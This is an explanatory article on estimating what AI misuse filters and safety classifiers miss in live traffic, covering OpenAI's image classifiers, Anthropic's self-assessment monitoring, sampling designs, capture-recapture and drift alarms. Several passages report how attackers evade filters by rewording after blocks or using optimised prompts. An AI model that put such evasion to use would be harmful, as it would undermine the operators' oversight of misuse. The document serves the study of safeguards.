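According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. It also said that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. The second figure follows from the first, because if the number of correct flags stays the same and the total falls to 52% of what it was, precision rises by a factor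 of 1/0.52, or about 1.92.

The table shows how this would work if the existing tool had raised 1,000 flags and 100 of them were correct. Only the 48% figure comes from OpenAI.

| | Existing tool | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Images flagged | 1,000 | 520 |
| Abusive images among them | 100 | 100 |
| False alarms | 900 | 420 |
| Precision | 10% | 19% |

With five abusive images instead of 100, precision would rise from 0.5% to just under 1%, and the same announcement would still be accurate. A doubling of precision therefore doesn't show how many flags are correct. It does show that the old tool's precision was at most about 52%, because at any higher precision the old tool would have found more abusive images than the new classifier's 520 flags could include.

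Still, both tools processed the same uploads, so a difference in prevalence can't explain the result, as it could if OpenAI had compared last year's precision with this year's. But the saving in reviewers' time would vary between platforms. If the new classifier kept its advantage in the table and cut false alarms by 53%, it would flag only 27% fewer images on a platform where half of the old tool's flags were right.

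"Roughly the same number found" doesn't show how much abuse either tool misses. If the uploads in the table contained 125 abusive images, both tools caught 80% of them, but if they contained 400, both caught only 25%. The two tools may also have found different images. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) says the uploads came from ChatGPT and rightly points out that the 48% is a reduction in review work, not an increase in detection.

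#### Results from other companies

Three companies tested the classifier before its release, and each reported a different kind of number. The company fal runs image and video models for developers, invideo AI makes videos from written prompts, and SafetyKit sells automated content review.

| Result | Share of what | Basis for the label | Could misses show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| fal: 72% confirmed as new CSAM | High-confidence flags | Reviewers' verdicts | No |
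| invideo AI: one in four led to a ban | Flagged cases | Decision to ban | No |
| SafetyKit: 90% detected | Cases with drawings or animations that sexualise children | Cases already identified as such | Only among those cases |

The first two resemble precision and the third resembles sensitivity, so averaging them or ranking the companies by them would make no sense. Even the first two are hard to compare. If fal and invideo AI had used the same threshold and definition of a correct flag, Bayes' rule would imply that the odds of an image being abusive were nearly eight times as high at fal. But fal counted only high-confidence flags, and banning a user may take more evidence than one image provides.

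The 72% is surprisingly high for such a rare harm. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, reaching 72% would take a likelihood ratio of about 25,700, so a classifier that caught 85% of abusive images could flag only about one benign image in 30,000. The published figure isn't enough to tell whether the high-confidence threshold is very strict, in which case the classifier probably misses a good deal of abuse, or abuse is more common on fal than one in 10,000.

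More such results will probably follow, and they will probably have the same gap. ROOST says that organisations must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC before they can use the classifier. Every user will therefore be able to measure its precision, but they won't learn what it misses from reviewing flags alone.

#### Detection by race and age

Offline testing found a weakness that none of the live results could have shown. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main signal flagged about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. The signal therefore missed about 39% of the abusive images tagged as Black, roughly two and a half to four times the rate for the other groups.

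The denominator is the number of abusive images in each group of the test set, and the racial labels can be wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance, and they conclude that children in these images are more likely to go undetected if the test set is realistic. The gap could partly reflect differences in the children's ages or in image quality. ROOST says that the classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children, and that OpenAI has not tested it on video.

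Race is thus another part of the case mix. If the classifier catches 61.3% of abusive images in one group and 88% of the rest, its overall sensitivity is 87% on a platform where that group makes up 5% of abusive images and 80% where it makes up 30%. A developer who built the next test set from the classifier's flags would underrepresent that group.

The offline figures may be somewhat too high for every group. Somebody had to find the images from past cases, perhaps with the help of an earlier classifier, and abuse that is hard to detect is less likely to become a case. The test set therefore has the verification bias described earlier. Outsiders can hardly check this, because possessing such images is a crime in most countries.

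### A miss rate from prompts meant to cause violations

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports miss rates for another image product, measured on 3,112 prompts that the company wrote to produce images that break its rules. OpenAI let the model generate the images, then checked whether its filters would have caught the bad ones. The reference label was the consensus of ten judgements by an automated grader. OpenAI warns that the results don't represent production traffic.

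| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the filter on prompts | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the filter on images | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by either | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed, as a share of all images generated | 0.87% | 0.84% |

In thinking mode, a model reasons before it draws and often turns a harmful request into a harmless picture. This mode produced too few violations at first, so OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect enough. The 464 images are therefore not fully independent cases.

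The share of attempts that end in an undetected bad image is almost identical with and without thinking mode, even though the filters miss 12.5% of bad images with it and 3.9% without it. The likely reason is the mix of cases, as in Karne's experiments on requests that a model would already refuse. The safer model removes the easy violations itself, and those that remain are harder for the filters to recognise. A filter's sensitivity could therefore fall after a developer improves the model, even if no more bad images go undetected.

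Using ten judgements from one grader reduces the effect of its random errors but not its systematic ones. If the grader consistently misses some kind of violation, those images are absent from both the 685 and the 464, whatever the filters do with them.

### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

For text, Anthropic has published a detection rate for a method that it runs on real conversations. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) append a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, asking the model to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude answers with a few structured fields: whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence reason. This takes little extra computation because the model has just processed the conversation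 and still has it in working memory. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news account of the method, puts the extra computation at under 2%.

Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is a language model prompted with instructions on what to look for.

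#### Why 78% agreement is not 78% sensitivity

The 78% is a share of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, which include some benign conversations and leave out some harmful ones. Suppose there are 10,000 harmful conversations, and that classifier flags 20,000 conversations, of which 8,000 are harmful and 12,000 are benign. Self-assessment flags 78% of the 20,000, or 15,600.

In the worst case, the 15,600 include all 12,000 benign conversations and only 3,600 harmful ones. If self-assessment also misses the 2,000 harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed, its true sensitivity is 36%. In the best case, it catches those 2,000 and the other 8,000 harmful conversations, for a sensitivity of 100%. The agreement rate is 78% in both cases, so it can't narrow the range by itself, although neither extreme is likely.

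There is some reason to worry about the 2,000. Anthropic trained Claude to write these assessments by imitating a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and 凤凰网 lists as one of the method's weaknesses that the student model inherits its teacher's blind spots. If the stronger classifier runs on the same model or a close relative, both may miss the same conversations, and agreement between them would overstate sensitivity.

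The 1% has the opposite problem if the stronger classifier's verdicts also define what counts as benign. A harmful conversation that self-assessment catches and the stronger classifier misses would then be counted as a false positive. Such conversations matter most to Anthropic, since Zhang and colleagues say the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. The more of this misuse the method catches, the worse it would score on this test.

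Even at face value, a 1% false-positive rate means many false alarms. If the stronger classifier flagged one conversation in 1,000, it would flag only about 7% of the conversations that self-assessment flagged.

#### Finding misuse at scale

Anthropic gets round this by counting flags per customer. In 凤凰网's account, the system groups each day's flags by organisation overnight and sends accounts with several high-risk flags to the safety team. This changes the arithmetic considerably. If errors are independent, a harmless account with 50 conversations in a day has about one chance in 7,000 of collecting five or more false flags. An account with 20 harmful conversations would reach five about 95% of the time even if self-assessment caught only 40% of them. (Errors are not really independent, and a security researcher might trip the filter all day.)

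The method's successes fit this pattern. One review found more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse from a single customer of Anthropic's API, and Anthropic passed the evidence to NCMEC. In September 2026 the method also uncovered a group that was using Claude Code to automate romance-and-investment scams. These finds show that Anthropic's other filters had missed a good deal of misuse, but they don't show what share of all misuse the method catches. It could be good at catching customers with 100,000 violations and still often miss a person who asks one dangerous question.

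A single customer of that size also distorts prevalence when it is measured by counting requests. Child abuse would seem to rise sharply when the customer arrives and fall sharply after the ban, even though the number of offending customers changes by only one each time.

凤凰网 reports two further results that bear on whether the detection rate would carry over to other conditions. Across four models of different sizes, recall at the same 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data, detection of the missing category barely fell, with recall on fraud staying above 80%. The filters in Fomin's tests did much worse on unfamiliar datasets, though the percentages here also depend on how accurate the labels are.

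The method did far worse against people trying to get past it. Self-assessment lowered attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54% when it was used to block replies as they were written. 凤凰网 attributes this to feedback, because a blocked attacker knows at once which wording failed and can try another. Anthropic instead runs the checks silently afterward, so users can't tell when they have been flagged. A detection rate measured on people who don't know about the filter shouldn't be expected to hold once the filter starts refusing them.

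### Refusals and fallbacks

The oldest live figures for Anthropic's misuse filters are refusal rates, which measure false alarms almost exclusively. The original Constitutional Classifiers, published in January 2025, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in the test on 5,000 conversations described earlier, with sampling error giving a range of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points. Hardly any ordinary conversations concern weapons, so nearly all of the extra refusals were probably mistakes. The test could not have detected misses, because 5,000 random conversations might not include a single harmful one.

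Anthropic first deployed models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argued that the safeguards met the company's own standard. Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the original design with their two-stage system, which flagged 0.05% of production traffic in December 2025.

The nearly eightfold drop from 0.38% to 0.05% compares a share of conversations with a share of exchanges. If a conversation had eight exchanges and each had an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, about 0.4% of conversations would contain a flag. Flags probably cluster in a few conversations, which would lower that share, so the improvement is likely to be real, but its size is uncertain until both systems are measured in the same unit.

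For Claude Fable 5's biology filter, Anthropic reports fallbacks (switches to a weaker model) rather than refusals. In Anthropic's own testing, biology-related fallbacks across its products fell by about 85% after the August 2026 update. This figure does not measure the false-positive rate or a change in sensitivity, although most of the fallbacks that disappeared were presumably false alarms, such as those triggered by questions about lab results or school biology. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger fallbacks because Anthropic considers them dual-use.

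The announcement gives no miss rate for the classifier before or after the update, and the 85% drop in fallbacks doesn't imply one. Suppose the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks, ten of them for harmful requests. After an 85% drop, the new one causes 150, which could include all ten harmful requests or none of them.

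## Estimating what a classifier misses in live traffic

Counting a filter's misses requires looking for harm in the traffic it let through. The most direct method is to label a random sample of unflagged requests, which is expensive but requires very few assumptions. Other methods need few or no new labels, but they rely on assumptions about harm that nobody has seen.

### Random samples of unflagged traffic

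Suppose a filter leaves 10 million requests unflagged in a month, and 5,000 of them are harmful. An operator who labels a random sample of 10,000 should find about five harmful ones. Each sampled request represents 1,000 unflagged requests, so finding five gives an estimate of 5,000. But the sample could easily have contained two harmful requests, or nine. A standard 95% interval for a count of five runs from 1.6 to 11.7, so the interval for the total is roughly 1,600 to 11,700.

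If reviewers have also confirmed 5,000 harmful requests among the filter's flags, its sensitivity is 5,000 / (5,000 + misses). The point estimate is 50%, with an interval from 30% to 76%. The interval is too wide to tell a mediocre filter from a poor one, but it excludes a test-set sensitivity of 95%, which would imply only about 260 misses.

If a random sample of n requests contains no harmful ones, the upper 95% confidence limit on the harmful share is about 3/n. For a sample of 3,000, that limit is one in 1,000, so there could still be about 10,000 misses among the 10 million.

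The precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many misses the sample contains. To estimate the total to within 20%, the operator needs to find about 96 misses, which takes about 192,000 labels. At a minute each, that is 3,200 hours of reading. The operator could spread this work over 19 weeks by labeling 10,000 requests a week and pooling the results, provided the rate of misses stays fairly stable.

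Random sampling can't measure the rarest harms. If ten of the 10 million unflagged requests are for help with a biological weapon, a sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including one.

### Sampling by score

The filter's own scores can make the search more efficient, because unflagged requests just below the threshold are more likely to be harmful than those near zero. The operator divides unflagged traffic into score bands (strata), samples some bands more heavily than others and weights the results back:

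estimated misses = N1 × h1/n1 + N2 × h2/n2 + N3 × h3/n3

If a band has N unflagged requests and h of the n sampled are harmful, the estimated number of harmful requests in the band is N × h / n. The standard error of this estimate is N × √[r × (1 − r) / n], where r is the band's true harmful share. The standard error of the total across bands is the square root of the sum of the bands' squared standard errors.

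The table divides the same 5,000 misses among three bands and uses 10,000 labels in all.

| Score band | Unflagged requests | Misses | Sample | Expected finds | Misses each find stands for | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 100,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 100 | 440 |
| Middle | 900,000 | 1,800 | 2,500 | 5 | 360 | 800 |
| Low | 9,000,000 | 1,200 | 6,500 | 0.9 | 1,385 | 1,290 |

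The total standard error is about 1,580, compared with 2,240 for a simple random sample of 10,000. Reaching the same standard error without score bands would take twice as many labels.

The low band contains less than a quarter of the misses but accounts for two thirds of the estimate's variance. Its sample will usually contain zero or one harmful request. If the samples from the other bands contain as many harmful requests as expected, the estimate of total misses is 3,800 with none in the low band's sample, 5,200 with one and 6,600 with two.

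Moving labels to the upper bands, where reviewers find more harmful requests, can make the estimate less precise. With 4,500 labels in each upper band and 1,000 in the low one, the operator would find about 99 harmful requests instead of 26, but the standard error would rise to about 3,350, worse than with simple random sampling. There would also be a seven-in-eight chance that the low-band sample contained no harmful requests. The usual formula, with the observed share in place of r, would then give a standard error of zero for that band, even though the upper bound from the 3/n rule would be 27,000 misses.

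Low-scoring misses are a problem for existing filters. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) trained small probes to detect wrong verdicts by three open safety classifiers. On one dataset, a probe that used Llama Guard 3's internal activations recovered 35% of the unsafe items the classifier had missed, compared with 10% for a probe that used only the classifier's score. An operator may therefore get better results by forming the bands from a different model's score.

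Pinterest runs a version of this design every day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is more likely to sample items with many views and high risk scores. A small constant gives every item some chance of selection, and the estimate divides each item's result by that chance. With the same number of labels, using the risk scores raised the share of violating items in the samples by a factor of 6 to 11 across three policy areas.

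Their simulation also shows the danger of relying too heavily on scores. Weighting by the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, and weighting by its square narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%. Weighting by the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the plain score. Making the score much less informative widened the interval by 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value. A bad score therefore makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. However, the simulated violating items almost never had very low scores, so weighting by score would probably help less for a misuse filter that faces disguised requests.

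### Cost, privacy and data retention

Language models have made labelling much cheaper. Dobi and colleagues put the saving at about 95% per 1,000 labels, and in their examples Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy area. But the labeller's false positives are still a problem when harm is rare. In the example, a model that wrongly marks 0.5% of benign requests as harmful would add about 45,000 false misses to the low band's estimate unless people reread the apparent misses.

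The three-band sample would contain about 76 apparent misses, 50 false and 26 real, so people would reread less than 1% of the 10,000 requests. They should also read some of the requests that the model labeled harmless, because the model's own misses would otherwise go undetected.

Random sampling also means reading messages from people whom nobody suspects of anything. That is a stronger objection for private chats than for Pinterest's posts, but the intrusion can be small. A sample of 10,000 includes one request in 1,000, and a model can do most of the reading. Pinterest labels its samples using content and metadata without user identities, limits how long it keeps them, and takes no action against users based on the labels. An AI company might find it hard not to act if its sample revealed someone planning an attack, so it should decide how it would handle such a case before sampling starts.

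Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the operator keeps no copy of their requests. If the agreement allows it, the operator could select requests at random during processing, have a model label them immediately and store only the counts for each score band. Nobody could then reread the apparent misses, so the labelling model's false positives would remain in the estimate.

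The alternative is to leave this traffic out of the estimate and say so. If it included another 4 million unflagged requests, the estimate of 5,000 misses would still cover only the original 10 million. Scaling the estimate up to 14 million would assume that misuse is equally common under both arrangements, which may not hold because an attacker might well prefer the one that leaves no record.

### Working backwards from the flag rate

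An operator can also try to infer how much harm there is from the flag rate, which costs nothing to measure. Flags come from harmful requests that the filter catches and benign ones that it wrongly flags. With p as the prevalence:

flag rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

Collecting the terms that contain p and dividing gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, the formula introduced earlier for correcting a labeller's verdicts:

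p = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The example filter, with 95% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate, flags 2.093% of traffic when one request in 1,000 is harmful. From that flag rate, the formula correctly estimates that 0.10% of traffic is harmful. If the operator believes the false-positive rate is 1.9%, the estimate rises to 0.21%, and at 2.1% it is slightly negative.

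Measuring the false-positive rate to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 75,000 labelled benign requests from live traffic. If the operator instead labelled 75,000 random requests, about 75 would be harmful, which is enough to estimate the prevalence to within about 23% without the correction formula. The formula is therefore a poor use of expensive labels when a filter has many false alarms.

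The formula is also circular as a way to count misses, because it takes the sensitivity as given. Suppose sensitivity has fallen to 50%. The flag rate drops to 2.048%, and an operator who still assumes 95% sensitivity will attribute the drop to less misuse and calculate a prevalence of 0.05%. That implies about 5,200 harmful requests in 10 million, of which the filter missed about 260. There are actually 10,000, and the filter missed 5,000.

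Some analysts replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The model wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false-positive rate of 3.2%, so the study sets its estimate of the share of similar pairs to zero whenever the model matches fewer than 3.2% of pairs, even though some of those pairs may be similar.

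The study's confidence intervals allow for errors in the model's measured sensitivity and specificity, as Lee and colleagues recommend. An interval that reflects only the number of live requests would be far too narrow.

The formula fails when the filter doesn't respond to the harm at all. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied simulated conversations with a deployed food-ordering agent. The agent's automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which people confirmed 23 distinct defects. The gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, so its sensitivity and false-positive rate for these defects were both about zero, and the formula divides zero by zero.

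### Label-shift estimation

Lipton and colleagues extend the same idea to any number of classes, in a method they call black box shift estimation. The operator first runs the classifier on a labelled test set and records what share of each true class receives each verdict. These shares form the confusion matrix, C. If the items in each class stay the same in kind, then:

live verdict shares = C × live class shares

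The operator knows C and the live verdict shares, and can multiply those shares by the inverse of C to get the class shares. With two classes, this is the Rogan–Gladen formula. The method works even if the classifier is biased, inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as C has an inverse.

C has no inverse if two classes receive the same mix of verdicts. For example, if a filter gives well-disguised attacks the same mix of verdicts as homework questions, no amount of unlabelled traffic will show how many attacks there are.

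The method also fails when the case mix changes. The filter described earlier detects 92% of misuse requests in a test set where most of them are plain, but only 57% in live traffic, where most are disguised. With a 2% false-positive rate and a true prevalence of 0.1%, label-shift estimation based on the test set gives a prevalence of 0.061%. That estimate implies about 480 misses in 10 million requests, but the actual number is 4,260.

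The operator could treat plain misuse, disguised misuse and benign requests as three classes, and replace the single threshold with several score bands so that each class produces a different pattern of verdicts. The operator can then estimate a changed mix of the classes, but only for kinds of disguise already in the test set, and only if benign requests score as they did in testing. Benign requests outnumber the others so heavily that a slight change in their scores would look like a large change in misuse.

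### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. An operator can use the same method, known as *capture-recapture*, with two ways of finding misuse:

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

If two detection methods, A and B, search the same traffic, and B's chance of finding a harmful request doesn't depend on whether A found it, then the share of B's finds that A also found is an estimate of A's sensitivity. Suppose a filter catches 5,000 harmful requests, investigators working from tips and payment records find 2,000, and 1,000 are on both lists. The filter caught half of what the investigators found, so its estimated sensitivity is 50% and the estimated total is 10,000 harmful requests. Together they found 6,000, so they missed an estimated 4,000.

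This takes far fewer labels than random sampling, but people must confirm the requests on both lists as harmful, because false positives that appear on only one list inflate the estimated total. The overlap also has to be reasonably large. If the investigators found only 20 harmful requests and the filter had flagged ten of them, the confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 30% to 70%.

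A larger problem is that two detectors often miss the same things. Suppose both detectors are classifiers that catch 98% of plain harmful requests and 40% of disguised ones, and the traffic contains 3,000 plain and 7,000 disguised requests. Each classifier finds 5,740, and both find about 4,000 of the same requests even if their errors are independent within each type. The estimated total is then about 8,230 instead of 10,000, and the first classifier appears to miss 2,490 requests instead of 4,260. Another 5,000 harmful requests in a style that neither classifier ever flags would leave the estimate unchanged.

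The estimated total can also be too high, because the overlap will be too small if the investigators concentrate on accounts that the filter overlooks. With two text classifiers, though, the more likely problem is that both miss the same requests, which makes the total too low. In most of the pairs that Karne tested, the monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

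Zhang, Wang and Lei found that their automatic judge did better on defects visible in a single reply than on those visible only by comparing several turns. A second judge that also scored one reply at a time would probably share this weakness. A second detector should be more independent if it uses evidence from outside the text, such as payment records. Even then, an estimate of what two classifiers miss is best read as a minimum. A third detector would help reveal some of the dependence between pairs, but not harm that all three miss.

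### Drift alarms

Misuse changes, so an estimate of what a classifier misses can soon go out of date. Drift alarms monitor for such changes without labels, usually by comparing the classifier's recent scores with older ones.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested such an alarm on four classifiers and five kinds of change. Each of the 800 runs began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 prompts of a new kind, mostly harmful. The alarm used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference.

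The alarm went off in every run, but in 106 runs it either went off before the switch or also went off in a matching stream with no switch. The detections in the other 86.8% of runs were valid, and with the shorter window they took about 40 prompts on average.

Leong describes this as detecting a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy, and two results show why the difference matters. In one test, the changed traffic had harmful passages inside long harmless text. The alarm went off even though cutting the prompts to 1,000 characters had left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 examples. Another test used 22 prompts that attackers' software had optimised to fool one of the classifiers. That classifier gave most of them scores near 0.01, much like ordinary harmless prompts, and the alarm failed to go off in 38 of 40 runs. A score alarm can therefore fail to detect the same requests that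 the classifier misses.

Misuse is also too rare to move these statistics much. In simulations where the new prompts made up only part of the traffic, the KS alarm detected them in at least 80% of runs only when their share reached about 20%. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, did so at a share of 4%, after about 930 prompts, but that is still 40 times a misuse prevalence of one in 1,000.

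More varied benign traffic raised the KS alarm's false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 23.4%, and recalibrating on that traffic brought it down to 2.6%. On the same kind of traffic, CUSUM raised false alarms in nearly every stream in one run and in about 7% of streams in another.

Sandoval and Topcu tried a more targeted signal. They used one probe for flagged items and another for unflagged items to estimate how likely each of the filter's verdicts is to be wrong. If the probe for unflagged items is well calibrated, its average estimate is the share of unflagged traffic that is harmful, which is what an operator wants to know. However, the probe's calibration is least certain after the traffic has changed.

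The test of the alarm added ten held-out categories of harm, one at a time, to traffic screened by Llama Guard 3. The added share rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The alarm went off in all 100 attack runs, at a median share of 11.5%, by which time about 420 of the added items had arrived. It also went off in 14 of 90 streams with no attack. A KS alarm on the filter's scores detected all 100 attacks slightly later, at a median share of 13.4%, with no false alarms in the 90 streams.

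After an alarm, Sandoval and Topcu labeled new items and retrained the probes, which restored performance to within their tolerance in 79 of 100 episodes, using a median of 600 labels. That number is enough only because harm is common in their data. At one harmful request in 1,000, a random sample of 600 would more likely than not contain no harmful requests. When they ran several attacks in succession and added each to the reference traffic, two later attacks raised no alarm. Since items were labeled only after an alarm, nobody could tell whether those attacks had done damage.

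Drift alarms are useful for deciding when to draw a new random sample, but the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that a filter's miss rate is unchanged.

### Reweighting test results by live prevalence

An operator who knows how common each type of harm is in live traffic can also reweight test results to match. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with refusals by AI models. For each category of harm, they multiply the share of harmful test prompts that a model fails to refuse by how often the category appears in WildChat. The table converts the paper's appendix figures for Claude 3 Haiku to counts per million queries.

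| Category | Refused in testing | Queries per million | Not refused, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 7,900 | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 59,300 | 11,500 |

The refusal rates differ by less than 20 percentage points, but the last column varies about a thousandfold. The plain average of the four refusal rates is 90%, and the average weighted by prevalence is 82%. The same calculation works for a filter if you replace the refusal rate with the filter's sensitivity on each type.

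This corrects for the mix of categories but not for the mix of requests within each one. If live requests about violence are more heavily disguised than the test prompts, the 84.8% is still wrong. The weights can be wrong too. Yu and colleagues warn that WildChat is subject to sampling bias. Weights taken from a filter's own flags would be too low for the types of request it misses most.

Weighting by frequency also treats every unrefused query as equally harmful, so sexual content far outweighs self-harm. An operator worried about rare catastrophes would need to weight by severity as well. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed distinguish between levels of severity.

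### What a test report should state

Yu and colleagues found that 79% of those benchmarks rely mainly on the proportion of items that pass or fail, usually without a confidence interval. Readers can't work out from a single proportion how a filter will perform in live traffic. The table lists what a report on a deployed filter should contain, with invented results for the filter whose misses were estimated from the random sample.

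| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit, period and coverage | Requests in one month, excluding 4 million under zero-data-retention agreements |
| Threshold | The one in live use, unchanged during the month |
| Sensitivity on the test set, by type | Plain requests: 294 of 300; disguised requests: 40 of 100 |
| Precision of live flags | Reviewers confirmed 5,000 of 15,000 flags (33%) |
| Live false-positive rate | 10,000 wrong flags on about 10 million benign requests (0.1%) |
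| Misses in live traffic | 5 found in 10,000 random unflagged requests, or 1,600 to 11,700 in all |
| Live sensitivity | 50%, with an interval from 30% to 76% |
| Labels | A model labelled the sample, and two people reread every apparent miss and 500 requests it had passed |

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends that an operator who corrects any figure for labelling errors name the correction, give the size and design of the labelled set used for it, and report the labeller's sensitivity and specificity. The operator should also state which sources of random variation each confidence interval covers.

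The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, sets out a broader, five-step approach in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards, documents evidence that they are sufficient, plans regular reassessment, and then decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. AISI also wants outside parties to gather some of the evidence or review it.

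The table covers only part of this because it leaves out who the attackers are and what level of protection is enough. However, the evidence listed in AISI's summary consists of red-teaming, tests on existing datasets and automated attacks. Testers choose the harmful items in all of these, so none can measure what share of real misuse gets through. A random sample of unflagged traffic would fit into AISI's fourth step, regular reassessment.

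AISI's later work instead measures the effort needed to get past the safeguards. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues use red-teamers to estimate this effort, then feed the estimate into a model of how much it would deter real attackers. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds that new ways round the safeguards will appear after release, so the developer needs a continuous signal of risk, for example from repeated testing or a programme that pays people to report jailbreaks.

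For the gravest harms, measuring how long red-teamers take to get past the filter is probably the better approach. If only ten in 10 million requests seek help with a biological weapon, no random sample of practical size will show how many the filter misses. The red-team result depends on how closely the testers resemble real attackers, which operators can rarely confirm from live traffic. For fraud, harassment and other common misuse, operators can count the misses directly, and an estimate of attackers' effort does not replace that count.
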